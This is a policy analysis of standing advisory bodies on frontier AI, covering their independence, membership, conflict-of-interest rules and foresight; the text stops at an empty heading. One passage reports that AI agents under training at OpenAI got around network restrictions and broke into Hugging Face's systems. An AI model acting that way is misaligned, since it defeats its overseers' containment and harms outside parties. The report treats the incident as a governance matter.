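# Standing Advisory Bodies on Frontier AI: Their Independence and Their Foresight

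## The bodies, and what independence and foresight mean for them

A standing advisory body on AI is a group of experts with a continuing mandate to tell a government, or the United Nations, what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and what may come next. It gives advice but cannot make or enforce rules. The bodies described here differ in scope, but all deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. (EU law calls the class it regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".) These bodies are too new to have much of a record. The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel in February 2026, and the European Commission announced two groups of advisers on its AI law that June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of what anyone knows about keeping advisers independent therefore comes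 from older bodies in medicine, climate science and public finance.

The difference between an adviser and a regulator is clearest in the European Union. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page, the Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act together with national authorities from 2 August 2026. Outside experts can warn the AI Office about a model, in some cases through a formal "qualified alert", but the Office decides whether to act.

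The staff of a testing institute run the models and measure what they do, whereas an advisory body mostly judges measurements that other people have made. The main American example of a testing institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department office earlier called the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also helps write guidelines and works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, so officials rely on it for advice as well as test results. It is still an office inside a department, and its staff now report informally to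 the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

The UN has tried both a temporary commission and a standing body within three years. In 2023 the Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI to examine international cooperation. Its final report in 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the resulting panel, the earlier group was temporary, focused on policy and advised the Secretary-General. The new panel is a standing mechanism of the General Assembly, and its mandate is to produce annual scientific assessments, not to prescribe policy.

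A standing body can correct its advice the following year, which is useful in AI because the facts change quickly. A commission that dissolves after delivering its report cannot. But independence is a more pressing concern for a standing body, because its members have to think about the next budget and the next round of appointments, while a temporary commission has little to fear from the people it offends.

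### Five bodies

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel's remit covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain.

The EU has two such bodies. The EU Scientific Panel is made up of independent experts, recruited by the European Commission to advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models. The EU Advisory Forum, whose members come from industry, civil society and academia, has the wider brief of commenting on how the whole AI Act works in practice.

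The American counterpart is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which covers all of science and technology. President Trump re-established it by executive order in January 2025 (Federal Register, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2025). A temporary body commissioned PCAST's largest piece of AI work so far. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a White House task force, which had 120 days to settle questions of AI policy, commissioned a PCAST report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

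The fifth is mainly a publication, with a body set up to produce it. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated a recurring review of the science, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) is the latest edition.

| Body | Created by | Legal basis | Size | Term | Main output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | UN General Assembly | Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | 40 | Three years | Annual summary report; thematic briefs | UN General Assembly |
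| EU Scientific Panel | European Commission | AI Act, Article 68; Implementing Regulation 2025/454 | 60 | 24 months, renewable | Advice and alerts on general-purpose models | European Commission |
| EU Advisory Forum | European Commission | AI Act, Article 67 | 174, plus five permanent members | Two years, renewable once | Opinions, recommendations, written contributions | European Commission |
| PCAST | US President | Executive Order 14177 (January 2025) | Up to 24 | No set term for members; the council ends in January 2027 unless the President extends it | Advice to the President | Federal Register |
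| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley summit nations | Summit mandate | Over 100 contributing experts; advisory panel with nominees of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU | By edition | Review of the evidence on general-purpose AI | Bengio |

The governments' nominees in the last row sit on an Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair of the International AI Safety Report but does not write the report. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says in the front matter of the 2026 edition that the panel "provided technical feedback only". He and the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. The British government picked Bengio, according to its *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice. The secretariat, the staff who organise the work, is based in Britain's own testing institute.

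Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel and belongs to the EU Scientific Panel, so agreement among these three bodies is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Five questions to put to any of them

An advisory body is independent if it can reach and publish its own conclusions, and the people who appoint it, fund it, give it information or are assessed by it cannot change those conclusions or punish it for them. A body without independence risks capture, in which its advice steadily shifts towards the interests of an industry, a government or a funder. Capture may never happen, because those with power over the body may choose not to use it, but its members will still know that they could.

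*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, proposes a body of five to seven people to judge whether AI companies have given checkable answers about who can stop a dangerous project. Under the paper's test, a body's independence depends on who can remove its members and who pays them. Members of the proposed body would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Their pay would come from a pooled fund to which no contributor gave more than 20 percent.

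The paper also recommends a supervisor inside each AI laboratory and applies a NASA standard to that role. NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check any software whose failure could kill astronauts, because it considers one kind of separation insufficient.

Rosenbacke and colleagues designed the two-part test for a body that would judge companies but does not yet exist. They say their historical parallels are illustrations, not proof that such arrangements would work for AI. Three of them also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Both parts of the test are still worth borrowing, since dismissal and pay are the most direct ways to punish an adviser.

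They do miss the subtler ways of influencing an advisory body. Members with secure seats and independent funding can still depend on a company for every fact they use, or hand their draft to an official who softens it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raise these points in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, their critique of the Panel's first publication. (Dignum sat on the 2023–24 advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so this criticism comes from a supporter of the idea.) Combining the two sets of criticisms gives five questions.

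1. Who appoints? The Secretary-General recommended the UN Panel's members and the General Assembly appointed them. The President chooses PCAST's outside members, and two White House officials chair it.
2. Who pays? The UN Secretariat has to support the Panel "within existing resources", and voluntary donations come on top. PCAST's members work unpaid, with the Department of Energy covering the council's costs. For an unpaid adviser the question moves to the day job.
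3. Who supplies the evidence? The UN Panel warns in its preliminary report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Its own claims about capabilities, Tucker and colleagues object, rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.
4. Who edits? Governments approve the best-known summary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. The UN states that the AI Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Tucker and colleagues still find it unclear whether member states will filter what comes out, or even whether the Panel sets its own agenda.
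5. Who can remove? Neither the UN resolution nor the American executive order contains any rule on dismissing a member.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another, and PCAST is the clearest example. Its members are unpaid, so nobody can pressure them by threatening to cut their salaries, but this does little to protect the advice if a member runs a company that the advice affects.

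### Independent of whom?

Tucker and colleagues also distinguish between independence from industry and independence from states, which they call the more classic concern for an international panel.

The "independent experts" on the EU Scientific Panel are largely independent of AI companies, judging by their employers, but less independent of the European Commission. Most work in academia, and the others come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society, according to the Commission. The Commission created the panel, selected its members and receives its advice through the AI Office. Members serve renewable 24-month terms, so those who hope for a second term have some reason to maintain a good relationship with the Commission. None of this is evidence that any member has softened an opinion.

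The outside evaluators whom the developer Anthropic has promised to install in its own offices, with an employee's access, would be in roughly the opposite position. No government appoints them, so they could contradict any minister, but they would still have to worry about displeasing the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the plan lacks the protections that make bank supervision work, starting with the rule that a bank does not pay its own supervisor.

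PCAST has neither kind of independence. Its first 13 appointees are mostly technology executives, including the heads of Meta and Nvidia, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. The President they advise also picks them and decides whether the council continues. This arrangement may suit a president who wants to hear from industry, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that the council's assessments are neutral.

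The distinction matters in practice because reducing one kind of dependence can increase the other. Public money makes a panel less dependent on corporate donors but more dependent on a ministry, and private donations do the reverse. The UN Panel has some of both. The named funders of its preliminary report are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth originally came from technology. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture, but they object that outsiders cannot check, because the Panel named its donors without giving amounts or conditions and published no declarations of individual members' interests.

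### Why governments ask these bodies to look ahead

Foresight is the practice of judging possible futures and preparing for them. One part of it is horizon scanning, a repeated, organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later.

Governments want independence and foresight from their AI advisers because developers release new frontier models within months of the last ones, while laws and budgets take years. When the UN Panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, it said that sound decisions about AI depend on scientific evidence, but that the time to act may pass before that evidence is firm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Few governments can keep up with new models alone. According to the Reuters account in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, most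 countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable ones.

The Panel's history is a fair measure of how fast institutions move. UN member states agreed to set it up in September 2024, settled its terms in August 2025, and appointed its members in February 2026. The members first met on 3 March, more than 17 months after the agreement. They then produced their preliminary report in about four months, with a fuller one due in 2027.

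Between May and July 2026, AI agents under internal training and evaluation at OpenAI got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. On an annual cycle, the Panel would not have covered the incident until 2027, but it used its power to issue thematic briefs and published an assessment on 21 September. On 9 October the EU Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The White House commission to PCAST followed within a week.

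All three were reacting to something that had already happened or to fears already in the news, which falls short of early warning. The UN Panel's shortfall stems from its mandate. The UN calls the Panel an "early-warning and foresight mechanism", but its task under the General Assembly resolution is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and neither "early warning" nor "foresight" appears in the text. Existing research lags behind the models by the time it takes to do a study and publish it. In the OpenAI case, the first signs were in one company's network logs for about two months, where no literature review could have found them.

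The September brief looks ahead cautiously. It separates what the incident showed from where the same mechanisms might lead in more capable agents. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). This is a defensible way to write about the future, but the brief gives no date or probability, so it will be hard to judge later whether the Panel saw further than other people did.

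## Who gets the seats: industry, science, public interests and governments

Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and those companies have the most to lose from a harsh assessment. Any government that sets up an advisory body has to decide how to handle this conflict of interest. The UN seats company employees next to academics and asks all of them to act as private individuals. The EU puts independent experts on one body and interest groups on another. President Trump has filled PCAST largely with people from industry. Canada wants a new international board, which would seat only government officials if it follows the body it is modeled on.

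### The UN Panel: 40 names for 40 seats

Anyone outside the UN's own staff could apply. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) required a form and a CV of at most three pages by 31 October 2025. The post was unpaid. Governments could also nominate people, and the Secretary-General had to give their nominees "due consideration" but did not have to pick them. The UN General Assembly's resolution allowed at most two members of the same nationality and at most two with the same affiliation.

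More than 2,600 people applied, about 65 for every seat. According to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called the review independent, which overstates its independence because the digital office is part of the Secretariat he runs.

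The UN Secretary-General announced his choices for the scientific panel on AI on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). He recommended exactly 40 people for the 40 seats, so governments could accept or refuse the list but could not choose among candidates. The General Assembly accepted it eight days later by 117 votes to 2, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

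The American delegate, who had asked for the recorded vote, called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had picked its members, and said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The overreach charge would apply whoever sat on the Panel. The transparency complaint has more merit, because although the UN published its criteria and named its reviewers, a rejected candidate or a government cannot tell from a criterion such as "outstanding expertise" why one professor was chosen over 64 other people.

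Ukraine had a narrower objection. It supported the Panel but not Andrei Neznamov, the Russian nominee, who is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank. Its delegate saw a potential conflict of interest. Ukraine could not vote against a single nominee, so it abstained on all 40, and Neznamov took his seat.

The nationality limit restrains governments less than it seems to, because it applies to members' citizenship and not to where they work. Only two members hold seats as Americans, the same number as for China. But according to the biographies on the UN's *Panel Members* page, six members are at American universities and four more work for American technology companies or their subsidiaries. A quarter of the Panel therefore works mainly for American institutions, although the American government voted against the body.

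### The EU's two rooms

EU law requires every member of the Scientific Panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. In its call for candidates, the European Commission therefore excluded anyone employed by or under contract with an AI provider. Applicants also had to declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations of those it selects.

The European Commission opened the search for panel members in June 2025 with its press release *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and announced the appointments almost a year later. In the implementing regulation, *Article 3 Selection criteria and composition of the scientific panel* (2025) allows no more than three nationals of any country on the panel and requires at least four-fifths of the members to be nationals of the EU or the wider European Economic Area. On the Commission's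 list, 49 of the 60 members are EU or EEA nationals, one more than the minimum.

According to the University of Cambridge, three current and two former members of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence have seats on the EU panel. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* announces another three members, and ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, says ten of its members are on the panel. The UN's limit of two per affiliation would have kept at least one of the Cambridge members off. Such a limit excludes some experts, but it also makes it harder for colleagues who already agree to dominate a discussion.

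Members of the Advisory Forum, by contrast, are there because they have interests. The European Commission chose 174 of them from more than 700 applications and gave permanent places to two EU agencies and three standards bodies. In November 2026 the members elected two co-chairs. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese predictive analytics company, represents commercial ones.

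Forum members do not have to pretend to be neutral, which is an advantage over the UN's arrangement. When a company openly argues for what it wants, readers can allow for its bias. EU law also prevents interested parties from using the stronger instrument, the formal alert about a model. The weakness is that "commercial views" covers companies with different interests. A small analytics firm that buys access to a frontier model, for example, may want the developer to disclose far more than the developer would like.

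### AI safety organisations on the EU panel

A bar on company employees does not exclude people with other commitments. At least nine of the 60 members, or 15 percent, have worked for organisations that exist mainly to study or reduce the dangers of advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco announced the appointment of its research scientist Mantas Mazeika. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists Kamilė Lukošiūtė among its research scholars, and Markus Anderljung has been one of its directors. Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix have worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Adam Gleave has worked at FAR.AI, Jacob Hilton at the Alignment Research Center, and Hjalmar Wijk at METR, which measures what AI agents can do unaided. Yoshua Bengio is co-president of the non-profit LawZero. This count is based on members' careers rather than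 their current main jobs, so some of the nine also count as academics.

The best argument for seating them is that they do the work the panel is supposed to judge. The Commission wants advice on how to evaluate general-purpose models, on cyberattack risks and on dangers that emerge as models improve, and much of the practical experience outside the companies is in small non-profits. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an opinion piece from before the selection, called for specialists in advanced AI for this reason. It said earlier European expert groups had relied on generalists who knew public policy well but did not work closely with the technology. The October meeting on loss of control supports the case for specialists, since a panel of generalists would have had to learn the subject first.

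The objection is that a mission can bias judgement, as money can. CAIS, which employs Mazeika, says its mission is to get AI safety research into the structures that govern powerful AI, and that the panel's mandate falls "squarely within that objective". The statement is honest and unsurprising, but an industry association that wrote the same about its own nominee would alarm people. Members who have spent their careers on catastrophic risk may also give less time to existing harms, such as discrimination by automated systems.

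The nine members from the existential-risk field cannot outvote the other 51, and the panel's legal remit centres on systemic risk. The concern is more about who steers the panel. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, runs the meetings and also comes from this field, as the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The panel's independence rule would not catch this kind of problem, because it covers ties to AI providers and not beliefs. A sensible check would be whether the panel's early opinions cite and answer researchers who think the field exaggerates the risks.

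### PCAST: a council of executives

The President chooses PCAST's members without a Senate vote or an application process like the UN's or the EU's. In March 2026 Trump named the first 13, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Lisa Su of chipmaker AMD and Bob Mumgaard of the nuclear fusion company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Sriram, reporting for Reuters, describes all 13 as coming from industry. The co-chairs were David Sacks, then the White House's head of AI and cryptocurrency, and technology adviser Michael Kratsios.

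In May, Trump added Pam Bondi to the council, having removed her as Attorney General in April. Her role includes helping federal officials coordinate with the council's technology leaders, according to an Axios story that Guldogan (2026) cites. She is from outside the technology industry, but she is not a scientist or a representative of the public.

Under President Biden, PCAST had three co-chairs: Frances Arnold of the California Institute of Technology, Maria Zuber of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the President's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar. According to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), they presented the members with a report on how AI could speed up scientific research. The council kept its name and the type of presidential order behind it from one administration to the next, but it went from being led by scientists to having executives throughout, and a president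 who dislikes the present members could replace them as easily.

PCAST's membership became more important in October 2026, when the White House task force on AI commissioned the council's report on AI risk. The task force is formally the more senior body. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the task force's charter, lists the Vice President and the defence secretary among its members. Officials quoted in the article say the task force will defer to industry as the main vehicle for managing risks. Sacks, by then listed as a venture capitalist and an outside participant, is to take part in the task force while co-chairing PCAST. Gold reports that the task force also plans to consult frontier developers directly.

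"Model control and accountability", one of the report's three subjects, concerns products that Meta and Google make and that run on Nvidia and AMD chips. At least one member, Huang, had already taken a public position on it. He said at a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina in September that companies, not public officials, should be responsible for making products safe, and that governments should not regulate hypothetical harm, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. He may be right, but a report that reached the same conclusion a few months later would persuade few people who did not already agree, because readers could not tell how much of it came from evidence and how much from Nvidia's interests.

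The timetable is also awkward because the task force's 120 days, which began on 15 October, end in mid-February 2027, after PCAST's mandate is due to lapse.

### The American rule on balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to this kind of committee. Congress passed it in 1972, partly out of concern that industry groups were using official committees to lobby from the inside. The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and in relation to the committee's job. It also calls for safeguards against undue influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. But Congress did not define balance or expressly give anyone the right to sue over a lack of it.

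Courts have mostly been reluctant to fill the gap. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington heard a challenge to a cost-cutting committee that President Reagan had filled with business executives. Anti-hunger campaigners wanted a voice for people who depended on food aid. The court let the committee stand, reasoning that business people were a natural choice for applying business methods to federal spending. Six years later three judges of the same court split over a food-safety committee that had no consumer advocates. One judge thought it was balanced enough, another thought courts should not decide the question, and the third dissented in favor of the consumer groups, who lost. In 2008 the appeals court for the western states refused to hear health groups that wanted a place on trade advisory committees, because it found no workable standard in the Act.

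Courts do sometimes enforce the rule. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington found that a policing commission set up under Attorney General William Barr broke the law because all its members came from law enforcement. The judge halted the commission's work until it complied.

PCAST's membership resembles that of the policing commission, but the government would probably defend it as it defended the Reagan committee. Lawyers for the White House could argue that a council meant to strengthen American technology needs people who run technology companies. That argument is stronger for advice on chip factories than for advice on who should be responsible for a dangerous model, where people outside the industry have an obvious stake. A plaintiff would still face another obstacle, because challenges to federal committees usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers agencies but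 not the President, and the President chose these members himself. Critics therefore can't rely on a court to rebalance the council before it reports.

### Officials only: the proposed Technology Stability Board

Canada's proposal would exclude both companies and academics. Prime Minister Mark Carney and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, have called for a Technology Stability Board similar to the Financial Stability Board, which central banks, finance ministries and financial regulators set up to watch for risks to the world's financial system. Seats on the Financial Stability Board belong to institutions, so there are no applications or votes on individual members. A central bank governor attends because of her office, and her successor takes her place when she leaves it.

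Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, had proposed the idea before the Canadian campaign, as a "Geotechnology Stability Board" paired with a scientific panel like the one on climate change. Scientists would establish the facts and officials would use them to keep the system stable. A board of officials makes more sense with such a panel than by itself, since few finance ministries or regulators employ anyone who can judge a frontier model.

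In April 2026 the Financial Stability Board was asking its members about the risks of Mythos, an Anthropic model with a strong capacity for cyberattacks, so that regulators could pool what they knew (Claims Journal, 2026). That was quick, and it suggests what officials can offer, because bank supervisors can put questions to the banks they oversee and a professor cannot. Outsiders get a say later, when they can improve a draft but others have already decided what it is about. In July the board held a virtual meeting on its draft report about sound practices for using AI in finance. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told those present that staff wanted their comments before finishing the report (*Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

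Canada's proposed board would do more than advise. Solomon said in September that it would evaluate AI models before release to check that they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, which would make it partly a testing institute, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. In November a group of civil-society organisations and researchers asked EU leaders to back the board, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The board was still a proposal in early December 2026. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that the need for it had become more urgent, but he did not answer directly when they asked whether it was confirmed or still theoretical, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

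It also runs against the American-drafted Carolina Principles, which Canada and all the other G20 countries endorsed in September. Under the principles, governments should avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The principles are not binding, and Canada could argue that a board without legal powers does not regulate anyone. But the board would be of little use without the countries where the leading developers are. Krasodomski (2026) makes a similar point in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, arguing that Britain could use its coming G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China.

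A board made up only of government officials would be formally well protected from industry but would have no protection from governments, because its members would represent them. A finance official who publicly contradicts her minister, for example, would soon lose her position as the ministry's representative.

### The seats by employer

Members' main employers give a rough measure of how the existing bodies differ. The table below counts each UN Panel member once, under the first current employer in the member's UN biography. A professor who also has a start-up counts as a university employee, and a public research agency counts as government. Neznamov counts under Sberbank, although his biography lists a research institute first. The UN names no employer for Haitao Song, so he counts under Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which the Associated Press gives as his employer. The EU panel's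 published list gives no employers either, so the table uses the Commission's general description of the membership. The PCAST column follows Sriram's description of the first 13 members.

| Main employer | UN Panel (40) | EU Scientific Panel (60) | PCAST, first appointees (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 8 (20%) | None reported | 13 (100%) |
| University | 27 (67.5%) | Most | 0 |
| Non-profit | 1 (2.5%) | Some | 0 |
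| Government or public research body | 3 (7.5%) | Some | 0 |
| Not stated | 1 (2.5%) | – | 0 |

Four of the UN's eight company members work for large American technology businesses: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. The other four are Neznamov; the co-founder of a Spanish quantum-computing and AI firm; the head of a small coastal-mapping company; and the journalist Maria Ressa, who counts here only because she co-founded the news company Rappler. Without her, the share of company members falls to 17.5 percent.

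The count misses some commercial ties. At least three of the Panel's academics have founded or co-founded companies, and Jian Wang, who appears in the government row as director of Zhejiang Lab, built Alibaba's cloud business. A strict reading of the EU's independence rule might have excluded several of these people. The count also understates how much attention the UN Panel can give to the public interest. It shows only one non-profit employee, but one of the academics, Sonia Livingstone, is a leading researcher on children's rights online.

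### Does excluding industry cost knowledge?

Supporters of giving companies seats say that a body without them will always be out of date, because much of what matters about frontier models never appears in a journal. Opponents reply that companies should not judge their own products. Both claims are plausible, and the membership lists offer some way to test them.

The UN Panel includes eight company employees, but none of its biographies mentions OpenAI or Anthropic, the developers of the two leading families of models. Sriram's list of PCAST members doesn't mention either company. On the UN Panel, Barral's biography describes work on healthcare, and Tadesse's describes a laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to social problems. Nickel is the only one of the eight whose biography includes the term "frontier AI". These people are accomplished, but they are the wrong choice for a government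 that expects them to know what the next models can do.

Confidentiality also limits what company members can contribute. Guterres said that members would act independently of any company, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026), but a promise to the UN does not cancel a duty of confidentiality to an employer. An engineer on the Panel who learned of a dangerous result at work could not normally tell the other members about it. She could still help judge whether a published benchmark means much or whether a claimed safeguard would survive real use. That judgement is valuable, though some people outside the companies have it too.

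The EU has found two partial substitutes. The first is to appoint former insiders, such as Jacob Hilton and Miles Brundage, who both sit on the Scientific Panel and used to work at OpenAI. Their knowledge of how a laboratory runs will become outdated, but the two-year term lets the Commission bring in people who have left more recently. The second is a separate Signatory Taskforce for companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The taskforce spent part of its fourth meeting on the code's safety and security chapter. Companies can explain their practices there without helping to write the experts' advice. Even a Tech Policy Press article that favoured tolerating research grants and testing contracts from industry called for a decent number of members with no such ties.

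The loss from excluding companies therefore seems real but modest, and much of it can be recovered. It would be larger if the companies refused to talk, but putting a few of their employees on the panel would not solve that problem either. A body needs a right to information, which giving companies seats does not provide.

The risk of including company employees depends heavily on how many there are. Four employees of big technology companies on a panel of 40 can argue for softer wording, but 36 other people can object. When all 13 of the first appointees come from industry, any objection has to come from a competitor or from a member willing to annoy the rest. There is no documented case yet of company members softening an AI body's findings. PCAST's risk report will be the first serious test, though its critics will find it hard to tell bias from honest disagreement.

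On present evidence, the EU's separation is the better design for a body that assesses frontier developers. It gives up some knowledge but makes clear who is speaking for whom. The UN's mixture is defensible for a panel that summarises published research on every kind of AI, because readers can check the sources.

### What public-interest members add

Committees publish joint reports and seldom record who contributed what, so there is little evidence of how individual members influence the advice. The fullest American example is the National AI Advisory Committee, whose members came from companies, universities, non-profits and civil society (NAIAC, 2025). Its recommendations covered civil rights in the government's use of data and a requirement for public summaries of how agencies use high-risk AI. By May 2024 it had also published material on AI and marginalised communities (NAIAC, 2024)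 and a statement that attention to existential risks should not detract from existing risks.

This does not prove that the non-profit members were responsible, since company and university members may have wanted the same things. But a council of chief executives would be less likely to choose these subjects, and its members would have little reason to press for public reporting on systems that their own companies sell to the government.

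For comparison, when the UN Security Council discussed AI in 2026, the invited speakers were technology executives and Bengio, with none from civil society or the Global South, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. Its author, a former OECD official, criticizes the briefing for leaving out the effects of AI on jobs, inequality and society. As she acknowledges, the Council's mandate for peace and security partly explains this omission, so the choice of speakers cannot be the only cause.

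The EU Advisory Forum may eventually provide better evidence, because its non-commercial members have their own co-chair and their positions can be distinguished from those of business. At its November meeting, members split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents, both topics that the AI Office had chosen.

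## Conflict-of-interest rules, and whether ties change advice

An advisory body that excludes company employees can still have members with financial ties to companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research finding that most computer-science academics have at some point taken funding, an award or a salary from a big technology company. Any body that wants members who understand frontier models will therefore include some with such ties, and it needs rules for handling them.

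### Five tools, from weakest to strongest

The weakest tool is private disclosure, in which members give the organisers a declaration of interests listing their financial, professional and personal ties. This reveals the ties that a member remembers and admits to, so the organisers can act on them. But the organisers may not want to act after persuading a distinguished person to serve, and outsiders cannot see whether they ignored a conflict.

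Public disclosure brings in journalists, rivals and other outsiders, who have more reason to look. Britain's Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, publishes its members' declared interests. Its *CST register of members' interests* shows that Lord Browne of Madingley chaired the supervisory board of an oil and gas company, and gives the date when he stopped. Readers of the council's advice on energy could take that into account, but they would have to guess how much it affected the advice. Disclosure also adds little when a tie is already well known. Readers of PCAST's risk report would learn nothing new if Jensen Huang declared that he runs Nvidia.

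Recusal means that a member takes no part in any matter in which he or she has an interest. It suits committees that judge one product at a time, because a member with shares in a drug company can sit out the review of that company's drug and return for the next one. A general report on frontier AI is harder to divide up, since most of it bears on the same few companies. A member with Google funding might have to miss half the meetings. Recusal also doesn't undo earlier influence, such as a role in choosing the questions for the body to study.

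A cooling-off period is a required wait between working for a company and judging it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors of AI companies wait both before and after auditing. The first wait gives old loyalties time to fade, and the second makes it less tempting to please a future employer. Waiting has an unusually large drawback in AI because an engineer who left a laboratory two years ago has missed several generations of models. A long wait might also have kept Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author and a former OpenAI employee, off the EU Scientific Panel.

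Exclusion bars people with certain ties altogether. It deals with the clearest conflicts and relies less than the other tools on someone's willingness to confront a colleague. How well it works depends on how those ties are defined. A narrow definition lets in people with ties that its drafters did not think of, and a broad one can leave few eligible experts in a small field. Neither addresses bias that comes from beliefs, and the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias, as well as of conflicts, can undermine a report however competent the panel.

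### The UN rule

The UN General Assembly requires candidates for the UN Panel to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so. This requirement is broad, but the resolution does not specify who judges the disclosures or when a member must step aside. It also does not specify whether the public may see the disclosures, although it calls for donations to the Panel to be public. UNRIC reports that Ukraine complained about a Russian member's post at a state-owned bank, but the resolution named nobody who could rule on the complaint.

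Politics explains much of the vagueness. According to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel, so they settled for a loose resolution. Oweke used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He points out that a plenary of member states decides the conflict-of-interest rules for each of the climate and biodiversity panels. On the UN Panel, the co-chairs and vice-chairs must write and apply the rules themselves. This keeps governments at a distance, but it leaves the rules to members who have interests of their own.

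The UN assessed members' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary, according to Kahl's blog article *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026). Without the declarations, outsiders cannot tell how many members agreed to such measures or what the measures were.

The UN does not appear to have published the declarations. On 21 September 2026, more than seven months after the appointments, its list of members still had only short biographies, which reveal some ties. Vukosi Marivate's, for example, mentions a company he co-founded and a university chair named after the bank Absa. But none lists shareholdings or research grants from companies.

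The UN says that disclosure and the rule that members serve as private individuals help keep the Panel's advice impartial. They may help, but the public cannot yet verify this.

### The EU rule

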